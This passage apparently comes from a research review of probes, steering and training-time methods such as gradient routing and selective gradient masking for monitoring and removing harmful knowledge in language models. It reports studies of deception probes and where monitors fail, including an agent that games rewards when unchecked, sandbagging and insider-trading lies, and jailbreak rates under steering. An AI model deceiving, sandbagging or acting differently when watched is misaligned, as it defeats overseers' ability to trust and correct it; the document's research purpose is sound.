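Researchers test this by steering, or by *ablation*, which removes the direction to see whether the output depends on it:

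*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

Here *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1. Both tests need a comparison, because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model selects its output language, repeats its steering with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors had the same effect, the effect would not depend on the chosen direction.

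Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this kind of test to a probe that detects true statements in Gemma 2 9B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features. They ranked the features twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how much they affected the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that were important for both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that were important only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe relied partly on information that the model hardly used for its answers.

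The results for harm depend on the intervention. When Shah and colleagues ablated the main harm direction, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests rose only from 89% to 91%, and ablating all 55 directions gave the same result. The model may still use information about harm, since a second set of probes found the same information elsewhere in the activations. Steering away from the main direction had a much larger effect, and at one setting made every response safe. It also cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak on Llama from 94% to 50%, but on Qwen2-7B the jailbreak succeeded every time with or without steering.

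The Olmo 3 study steered the model by adding or subtracting the harm direction and measured how often it refused. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Adding the direction made it refuse far more often, in some cases almost always. Subtracting it reduced refusals only slightly. Directions from the earliest checkpoints didn't reliably change refusals and often made the output incoherent, even though their AUROC on the original test had been very high.

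This appears to conflict with Shah and colleagues' results, because steering towards harm produced refusals in one experiment and steering away from it produced safer answers in the other. Both results could hold if the direction marks a request as harmful while the model processes it and affects the content of the reply while the model generates it. Strong steering might also produce muddled replies that a safety classifier labels harmless.

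Refusal is an imperfect measure of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so a test that only counted refusals would not have distinguished them. The two directions had opposite effects in a task designed to separate them.

Recognising harm may also be separate from producing it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on a model's weights instead of its activations. They collected a jailbroken model's answers to harmful requests and estimated how much each weight helped to produce them. They set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed at most one weight in 100,000 but greatly reduced harmful answers,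 even under jailbreaks. Removing weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. A probe trained to detect harmful requests may therefore find information that the model uses to recognise harm but not to produce it. The separation between recognising and producing harm was much clearer in models with safety training than in pretrained ones. In Olmo 3 it emerged gradually during the later training stages, which fits the finding that harm directions from those stages steer the model more effectively.

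### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A probe used only to monitor conversations has to keep predicting its label on new text, but the direction it finds doesn't have to control the model's behaviour. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. This label is broader than toxicity, because a request for medical advice can be high-stakes without being harmful.

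GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on similar subjects. It then scored the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those that scored 4 to 7 or that GPT-4o was unsure about. They also removed texts with too many words that gave away the label, such as "minor" and "trivial". Even so, a classifier that only counted words could label 88.9% of the training texts correctly.

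The researchers trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The main design, an *attention probe*, learns one direction that gives each token a stakes score and another that sets the token's weight in the average. The AUROC was above 0.99 on new texts written by GPT-4o and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets that GPT-4o had labelled. To check these labels, the researchers rated 20 examples from each dataset, with two people rating each example.

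| Dataset | Type of text | Reviewers agreed with each other | Reviewers agreed with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot | 80% | 89% |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 78% | 84% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 85% | 93% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 85% | 92% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 58% | 75% |
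| ToolACE | Machine-written conversations with software tools | 79% | 87% |

The labels are fairly reliable, since the reviewers agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other. But only the first two datasets consist of real conversations. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 on the chatbot conversations, so it transferred well to the dataset closest to its intended use. The probe also did much better across the outside datasets than a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned more than the vocabulary of its training texts.

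These scores are probably still somewhat too high. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous examples from the test sets as well, which leaves out the hardest decisions. GPT-4o also labelled both the training texts and the tests, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" instead of a more general one.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. If 1 conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's flags would be correct. The researchers therefore propose using the probe as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model. The probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already produced.

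Single words could still mislead it. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". It also missed requests that described unethical acts in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering". On the mental health posts, it wrongly flagged short remarks like "What's the schedule?" and did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors.

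Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset to the training data improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the best language-model monitor on the datasets where the researchers tried this. GPT-4o had labelled those examples too, so part of the improvement may come from the probe learning how GPT-4o applies the label to each kind of text.

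## Using labels to place or supervise a concept inside the network

A direction that researchers find after training depends on what the model happened to learn. It may overlap with other concepts, and the model may hardly use it. Developers can instead use labels during training to choose which part of the network represents a concept.

### Gradient routing

During training, a program measures the model's prediction error on each text and calculates a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that error. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking part of the gradient calculation depending on the text's label.

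The program works backwards from the output towards the input. For a unit *v* that feeds into later units *u*, it computes

∂*L*/∂*v* = Σ α × ∂*L*/∂*u* × ∂*u*/∂*v*

where *L* is the error and the sum runs over the later units. The developer sets α for each text and each connection. If α is always 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 for a connection, no gradient passes back through it. The model still uses every connection when it predicts the text, so routing changes only what it learns from the text.

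In one test, researchers chose the direction for a concept in advance. They trained a 303-million-parameter model and, whenever the next word was "California", blocked the gradients through all but the first entry of the activation in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that entry made the model write about California. The entry was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not blocked gradients for those words.

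This is encouraging for weak labels, because labelling one word was enough to place a broader topic. But it also means the developer doesn't fully control which concept ends up in the chosen place. If a developer routed scam emails to one entry, that entry might also respond to news reports about scams.

Cloud and colleagues also used routing to remove knowledge, in this case a small model's ability to predict children's stories that mention trees or forests. They added extra units to the model, routed stories labelled as mentioning trees or forests to those units, and deleted the units after training. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but when all of them had labels, the effect of filtering was harder to undo by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of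 text routed.

In a larger test, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting these units raised the loss more on ordinary web text than on a set of biology texts. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge returned. After this, the loss was 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. The 0.18 rise is modest and means that the model gives the correct token about 17% less probability. The rise was nearly as large (0.17) when they left the 20 routed words out of the loss calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

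Labels can also be missing in a way that a model can exploit. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid, and let it see whether anyone would check which one it had reached. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when someone would check and to head for a nearby ghost otherwise. Using routing, the researchers trained a separate component for each destination on the checked episodes, then ran the agent with only the diamond component. When 5% of destinations were checked, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many checks. However, the method works only if the remaining component can function on its own, which may not be possible for more complicated behaviour.

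### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) and tested it with deliberate label errors. They reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject, which in practice might be weapons or fraud. In their first test, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in the layer's other main component. What happens during training then depends on the label:

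| Label | When the model predicts the text | When it learns from the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | All weights are active | The program discards the gradients for the ordinary weights | Reserved only |
| Safe | The reserved weights are off | Learning is normal | Ordinary only |
| None | All weights are active | Learning is normal | All |

If the labeller confidently marks the parcel scam email as fraud, training on the email changes only the reserved weights. Training on a recipe confidently labelled safe adjusts the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones, so that deleting the reserved weights later does less damage. Texts the labeller is unsure about go into the unlabelled group. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

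The original method blocks gradients as they pass through the activations, which also changes the gradients for weights further back. It also lets the target text update some ordinary weights. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the ones for the ordinary weights. This seems to make a large difference. When Shilov and colleagues applied the original method to Wikipedia, the fully trained model was only about as good as a filtered model that had completed a fifth of its training.

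### Spanish stories with missing labels

For the first test, the researchers trained 64-million-parameter models on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could control the rate of labelling errors exactly by moving a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them. For comparison, they trained filtered models on everything except the Spanish stories that were still labelled.

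Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few Spanish stories. SGTM was less affected, and with 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, it removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. However, the SGTM model learned English more slowly. At the end of training, it predicted English about as well as the filtered model did after 80% of its training.

To measure how much Spanish reached the ordinary weights, the researchers trained standard models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount of Spanish that gave a standard model the same loss as SGTM after deletion:

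leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for filtering. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models.

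These figures may be too low. Deleting weights can give Spanish words extremely low probabilities without removing everything the model has learned about them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by adjusting the output probabilities before measuring the loss, but not when measuring leakage.

The test is also easier than separating harmful text from text about harm, because Spanish and English stories have few words in common, whereas the scam email and the news report about it share whole sentences. The labels were apparently missing from a random sample of the Spanish stories, but a real labeller is more likely to miss one type of text, such as politely written scams. The virology test is closer to this situation because its labels covered only 20 words, but its effect was much smaller.

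### Biology in Wikipedia

The second test used labels from a real classifier, Wikipedia's own, which gave each article one topic label. The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An article on medicine may contain a good deal of biology, so even a correct topic label leaves some of it unmarked. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

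Raw losses are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them to a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means a model trained on all of Wikipedia could reach the same loss with 95% less computation. A negative penalty means that model would need more computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
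| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter, but less than the weak filter. Both filters improved general knowledge because the researchers gave every model the same amount of training, so the filtered models trained more on other subjects. The paper reports a 6% penalty on general knowledge for SGTM. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed military subjects instead of biology.

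The researchers then tried to restore the models' knowledge of biology by fine-tuning them on a mixture of biology and other articles. A model treated after training with RMU, a method that scrambles its representation of a subject, regained the lost performance after 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and both the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model needed 92 million. Part of the SGTM model's resistance could come from its being slightly worse overall. When compared with filtered models that started with the same loss on general knowledge, it was about as resistant as the weakly filtered one.

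SGTM's penalty on biology was already 85% before deletion, when the model should still have known the subject, which complicates the idea that SGTM stores biology in a known place. The model never learned biology well because the reserved part was small and biology articles could train nothing else. With a larger reserved part and some shared weights, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. This version removed less biology than either filter, but more of the loss came from deleting the reserved weights. It would therefore be a better starting point for a developer who wanted to monitor a concept in those weights instead of deleting it.

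### Why unlabelled text can land in the right place

Nothing in SGTM directs an unlabelled Spanish story to the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues suggested an explanation they call *absorption*. Training on labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved weights. The model then also uses these features to predict unlabelled text on the same subject. This reduces the prediction error, so the ordinary weights get a weaker training signal to learn the same features.

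A simplified model shows how this could work. Suppose that predicting Spanish requires one feature, and that the reserved weights supply an amount *u* of it and the ordinary weights an amount *v*. Both start at 0. The remaining error is 1 − *u* − *v*, and each text changes the weights it can reach in proportion to this error. All Spanish text changes *u*, but only the unlabelled share, *m*, changes *v*. The ordinary weights therefore learn *m* times as fast as the reserved ones, and when the error reaches zero

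*v* = *m* / (1 + *m*)

If 20% of the Spanish text is unlabelled, the ordinary weights learn a sixth of the feature, and deletion removes the rest. If the developer filtered out the labelled text instead, the ordinary weights could eventually learn the whole feature from the remaining 20%.

Absorption depends on unlabelled text being able to use the reserved weights. DEMix, a method that Cloud and colleagues tested for comparison, doesn't meet this condition because it has separate components for target text and other text and runs only one at a time. Unlabelled target stories pass through the ordinary component, which has to learn them from scratch. As expected, deleting the target component removed the target knowledge only when every target story had a label.

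To look for absorption, Shilov and colleagues gave a trained SGTM model new stories without labels and measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights. The reserved weights received much larger gradients from Spanish stories than from English ones. The researchers think the process reinforces itself, because weights that already specialise in Spanish receive most of the updates from further Spanish text.

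This is weaker evidence for absorption than the researchers take it to be. They trained the model with perfect labels, so the test shows what happens to unlabelled text once the separation is complete, not whether the separation would form when labels are missing. The ordinary weights also received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the very low leakage. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. The leakage figures and the failure of DEMix are better evidence for absorption.

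### Harmless text with a harmful label

Because of absorption, systematic false alarms could do more harm with routing than with filtering. Suppose a labeller flags 60% of song lyrics as harmful because of their swearing, as in the earlier example, and leaves the rest unlabelled. In the simplified model, *m* is now 0.4, so the ordinary weights end up with 29% of whatever feature the model needs to predict lyrics, and deletion removes the other 71%. A filter would have left 40% of the lyrics in the training data, and the model could still have learned the feature from those.

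Safe labels would limit the damage, because the model has to predict safe-labelled text with the reserved weights switched off. But a labeller that often mistakes lyrics for harmful text is unlikely to confidently label many lyrics safe.

Shilov and colleagues varied the false-alarm rate in the bilingual test. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at most error rates, particularly when the labeller found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. SGTM was usually worse on English. These errors were apparently random too, and the safe labels were always correct. With labels like those from the SafeLM classifier, the reserved weights might end up storing source code and domain records.

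### Filtering single tokens

Filtering can also target individual tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford keep each document but prevent the model from learning to predict selected tokens in it. Those tokens remain visible as context in one version of the method and are hidden by a placeholder in the other. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

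The researchers first had to label individual tokens. They started with about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, by at least four standard deviations. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active at all, so that it could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

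The researchers then used these weak labels to train a labeller that needs less compute, a linear probe on the activations of a much smaller model. That model combines two networks, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because telling a medical virus from a computer virus may require the words on both sides. The probe's F1 score on web pages was 0.89, but this measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which the researchers describe as systematically noisy.

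Filtering tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering documents but reduced biology ability less, and this advantage grew with model size. An unfiltered model could match the medical-text loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model that had the medical tokens hidden with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These ratios are not comparable with the SGTM penalties because the subjects, texts and model sizes were different.

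### How much noise token filtering can tolerate

The paper's abstract describes filtering as robust to noisy labels if the model is trained with enough computation, but one of its own experiments found filtering to be very sensitive to noise. Rathi and Radford flipped a share *r* of the probe's decisions at random. The probe's accuracy *a* was 0.89, so the new error rate was

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

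Flipping 10% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less effect once the error rate was high.

They propose to fix this by lowering the threshold, so that the filter catches nearly all medical tokens along with many harmless ones. A large enough model can then learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In their experiments, lower thresholds gave a better trade-off as models grew, but also made the models worse overall. The researchers tested this only with their best probe. A poor labeller may give some dangerous passages such low scores that the filter would have to remove almost everything to catch them.

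Two tests of how probes learn from imperfect labels provide better evidence. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token inherited the label of its sentence or document. Probes trained on these labels were only slightly worse than probes trained on token labels. In the second, a probe on a tiny model labelled data for a probe on a larger one. The larger model's probe was more accurate than the tiny model's when the labels were for tokens, but less accurate when they were for documents. One possible reason is that the token probe had millions of labelled examples while the document probe had at most tens of thousands, and random errors cancel out more easily across more examples.

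### Recognising a subject the model hasn't learned

Filtering medicine out of the training data didn't prevent the models from representing it as a separate subject. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. But probes on the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suspect that the filtered models mainly separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

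That could be enough to control some behaviour. After the researchers fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions, the one trained without medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

This is compatible with the finding that toxicity is easier to suppress in a model trained on some 4chan text, because a model with no medical training can recognise medicine by its unfamiliar vocabulary, while toxic text is often made of ordinary words.

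### Supervising thousands of concepts

Another option is to supervise the activations directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to represent a large set of named concepts. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

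Before its output layer, Steerling-8B has a component that represents each concept by its own direction. The score for a possible output token *y* is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder:

score(*y*) = Σ φ(concept, *y*) + ρ(*y*)

In an invented example, the word "fee" in the parcel scam email might get a score of 3.0, made up of 1.2 from a fraud concept, 0.8 from a delivery concept and 1.0 from the remainder. Removing the fraud concept at this stage would lower the score by exactly 1.2, whereas an ordinary probe doesn't guarantee how much removing a concept would change the score.

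To make the fraud concept represent fraud, the developers add a concept loss to the training objective, which pushes each concept's activation to match labels on the training text. A concept may still carry information not covered by its name, such as a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model may also rely mostly on the remainder, which would make the named concepts nearly irrelevant. The developers therefore add further losses that penalise the remainder and encourage the components to carry independent information.

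### The Atlas labels

No existing set of labels was large enough, so the researchers built a labelling system called Atlas:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages.
2. A 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral wrote 10–15 free-form tags for each passage, which produced about 14 million different tags.
3. They grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones.
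4. A language model named each remaining cluster, and they merged near-duplicates until over 33,000 concepts remained.
5. They trained a small model to assign these concepts to new text, and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens.

Atlas uses the same teacher–student design as the harm classifiers on a much larger scale, but its labels record only which concepts are present. If a passage about a scam has no fraud label, training treats the label as unknown rather than negative. This is sensible because nobody can check 33,000 labels on every passage, but it makes ordinary precision and recall hard to measure.

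Madsen and colleagues instead had a language model rate each label's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the merged concepts 3.50. The small model's labels on new passages, the closest check on the labels used for the full corpus, averaged only 2.94. Human ratings of small samples of the tags and concepts were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's. The researchers count any score of 2 or more as a success, so a concept only has to be minimally present to pass.

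That standard may be adequate for topics like astronomy, but not for harm. A fraud label on the news report about the parcel scam would pass, because the report does discuss fraud. The ratings also don't show how many relevant labels the system missed.

Only 8 of the 33,732 labels in the labeller's vocabulary are "alignment-relevant". About 33,606 describe content, 80 describe tone and 38 refer to demographic groups. Even if all eight alignment-relevant labels were badly wrong, the average ratings would hardly change, so they are little evidence that the system can label harm or deception correctly.

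The researchers also designed a study to test whether people understand the concepts. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest *lift*:

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "customs" had a probability of 0.5% in passages labelled with a concept and 0.01% overall, its lift would be 50. In the first phase, people saw only the high-lift words, suggested a name for the concept, and rated how clearly the words belonged together. This is stricter than asking people to approve a name they have already seen. The study was designed to test whether the words form a recognisable idea and whether the machine-written name fits it as well as one written by a person. But a good name for a list of words doesn't guarantee correct labels on individual passages. The words "fraud", "victim" and "payment" would suggest the same name whether they came from scams or from court reports.

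The researchers report that larger models predict the concept labels more accurately and rely more on the concepts for their output. When the concept is harm, a model that predicts the labels more accurately may also reproduce more of the labeller's systematic mistakes.

### Training a model to lie detectably

Developers could also use a probe to change a trained model. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with deception. Training a model against a lie detector might teach it to avoid detection, so the experiment instead rewarded the model for making its lies easier to detect.

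One study trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using role-play scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie. GPT-4 had labelled the replies as honest or deceptive. The study then held the probe fixed and fine-tuned the model on the same examples. The training objective combined the probe's error with a penalty for changes in the model's output, because without the penalty the model quickly stopped writing coherent text.

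| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same role-play | Good | Better |
| Honest and dishonest instructions before factual statements | Good | Worse |
| Other prompts that give a reason to lie | Fairly good | Worse |

The original probe had also failed to detect lies about insider trading, and the fine-tuning didn't fix this. The model seems to have learned a cue that identifies lies in these role-play scenarios but not elsewhere. The author thought the cue was five times as likely to have no meaningful connection with deception as to reflect one particular kind of it. Letting the fine-tuning change fewer weights helped, but the probe still generalised less well than before.

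This was a small project on one model, so the result may not apply to other models or larger datasets. A reader suggested repeating the experiment with a probe that points in a random direction. If the fine-tuned model's lies became just as detectable along that direction, the improvement on the role-play test would be weak evidence that the original direction represented deception.

The narrow result contrasts with gradient routing, in which a label on the word "California" also captured related words. The different training objectives may explain this. During pretraining, a feature that responds to several places in the western United States helps the model predict many texts. In the probe experiment, any cue that separated the labelled lies from the honest replies was enough to reduce the probe's error.

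## Deception probes and the labels behind them

Most deception probes leave the language model unchanged and only read its activations. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. They run the model on texts labelled honest or deceptive and save its activations at one layer.
2. They choose which tokens to use, such as every token of the reply or only the last one.
3. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation. Its weights give the probe's direction.
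4. They run the probe on ordinary conversations and set the alarm threshold at a score that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treated each token as a separate training example with the label of its reply, so even "blue" and "whale" counted as deceptive when the model had been told to be dishonest. A regression on activations with thousands of entries can overfit a small training set, so the researchers rescaled the entries to the same spread and penalised large weights. A simple difference in means separated honest from deceptive replies about as well as the regression, but the regression was better at separating deceptive replies from ordinary chat.

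They chose layer 22 because it worked best on Roleplaying, one of their test sets, with an earlier Llama model. That gives the probe a slight advantage on Roleplaying, though the layer also worked well on their other test sets.

### Two training sets and four tests

The main training set, Instructed-Pairs, contains each true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The alternative is Roleplaying, in which Llama plays characters who have a reason to lie. In one example, a manager asks for evidence from an employee who has exaggerated their part in a project. The table shows how well the probe trained on Instructed-Pairs separated honest from deceptive replies.

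| Test | What the model does | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | Plays a character with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider Trading Report | Reports an illegal trade to its manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider Trading Confirmation | Answers when the manager asks whether it knew about the merger | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Follows an instruction to answer questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

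The third AUROC is imprecise because it depends on only 24 honest replies. The researchers also left out replies with ambiguous labels, such as a report that mentions a "tip" without admitting to inside information. When they counted these replies as honest or deceptive, the AUROC fell to 0.913 on Roleplaying and 0.978 on Insider Trading Report.

At the 1% threshold, the probe caught nearly all the deceptive replies. For Roleplaying, the researchers report both a 4% miss rate and 99.8% recall. The miss rate probably includes the ambiguous replies, since recall was 95.6% when those were counted.

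High recall is easier to reach here because the threshold was set on Llama's replies to Alpaca requests, which rarely involve deception, while every test scenario does. The probe gives higher scores even to honest replies in such scenarios, often above the threshold. A company that used the same threshold on conversations about fraud would therefore probably flag far more than 1% of honest replies. Even at a 1% false alarm rate, only about one alarm in 100 would be correct if one reply in 10,000 were deceptive.

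Among 9,994 ordinary replies, the two that the deception probe scored highest were to users who had asked for incorrect text. One user asked for an incorrect edit of the word "Appoint", and Llama offered "Banana". The probe also gave high scores to hyperbole, sarcasm and satire, which, like the incorrect text, don't deceive a user who asked for them.

Averaging over tokens caused other errors. In one scenario, a student hands in work late, apologises, and then invents a family emergency. The probe gave the lie a high score and the apology a low one, so the average fell just below the threshold. The researchers couldn't explain why the probe gave a very high score to a game show contestant who truthfully said he had not seen an episode.

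### Changing the training labels

The probe trained on Roleplaying made different mistakes. Its honest and deceptive training examples both come from scenarios with a reason to lie, so the topic doesn't help predict the label. On another set of role-play scenarios, its scores for honest replies depended much less on whether the character had a reason to lie. It did slightly better than the main probe on Insider Trading Report, but much worse on Sandbagging and at separating deceptive replies from ordinary chat. Training on these labels seems to have made the probe respond more to deception itself, but it also made the probe less useful for flagging deceptive replies.

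Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried following each reply with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then probing the activation after that answer. This probe caught more than 99% of deceptive replies on all four tests at the 1% threshold. It would have looked like the best probe on recall alone, but it gave high scores to every Sandbagging reply, including those in which the model had answered honestly.

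GPT-4o, reading whole transcripts, did about as well as the main probe. It had an advantage because it had supplied most of the reference labels, although it used more detailed prompts for labelling. The deception in these tests was fairly blatant, and Llama often described its plan in its written reasoning, so the results don't show that a probe can detect lies that a careful reader would miss.

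The researchers excluded a fifth test because they couldn't trust its labels. In this test, Llama has written fake endorsements for a colleague's research, and an auditor asks whether it has done anything questionable. Llama left out the endorsements about half the time. If every omission counts as deception, the probe's AUROC is 0.872. But Llama's reasoning showed no plan to hide anything, and it may not have realised that the task was wrong. Nobody can tell from this test whether the probe missed lies or correctly gave low scores to honest mistakes.

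### An instruction to lie or an intention to lie

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports on 2,000 probes trained with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. It uses analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among the factors that varied.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
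| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. They compared only three layers on Gemma, so the small share for layers doesn't mean that the choice of layer is unimportant. The analysis also used AUROC, which doesn't show the sudden drops in recall that changing the layer can cause.

The researchers then looked for a better instruction pair. Across ten deception datasets, the general "honest person" and "deceptive person" pair gave Gemma probes an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers made these choices using the test labels, so some of the gain is luck.

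They checked how much of it was real by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also wrote new scenarios for 16 types of deception. The probe matched to each type beat the general probe on 12 types, but was among the three best on only 8. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, though less reliably than the 0.108 figure suggests.

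The general probe did worst on MASK benchmark questions whose answers the model knew. Its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and admits that the company knew about a software problem before two fatal crashes. The general probe flagged this true answer, while a probe trained on "overt lie" instructions did not. The researchers suspect that the general probe flags true answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

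Deception probes may detect an instruction to answer falsely, rather than the intention to deceive that some researchers conclude they detect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on factual questions after instructing them to answer truthfully or falsely. Probes separated the two sets of examples almost perfectly. But in 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer anyway. The 27-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the real lies and 0.998 on these correct answers.

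The probe may therefore detect only that the prompt contains an instruction to lie. The result could also reflect an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out. Either way, the probe can't distinguish lies from correct answers in this dataset. The ordinary test couldn't reveal this because its labels were also based on the instructions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

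*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two tests of probes trained on Instructed-Pairs. In the first, the honest and deceptive examples have identical answers and differ only in the prompt, as in the training data. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. In the second, Roleplaying, the answer determines whether an example is honest or deceptive, and the best probe had an AUROC of 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a larger model may help.

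### Obedience mistaken for honesty

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because von Klinski and colleagues found serious failures in Llama 3.3 70B as well. They tested eight earlier probes on characters with false beliefs, such as the flat-earther, first with each answer after its own prompt and then with true and false answers after the same character description. They also built three tests in which some other property points the wrong way:

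- **Likelihood:** examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without any instruction to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

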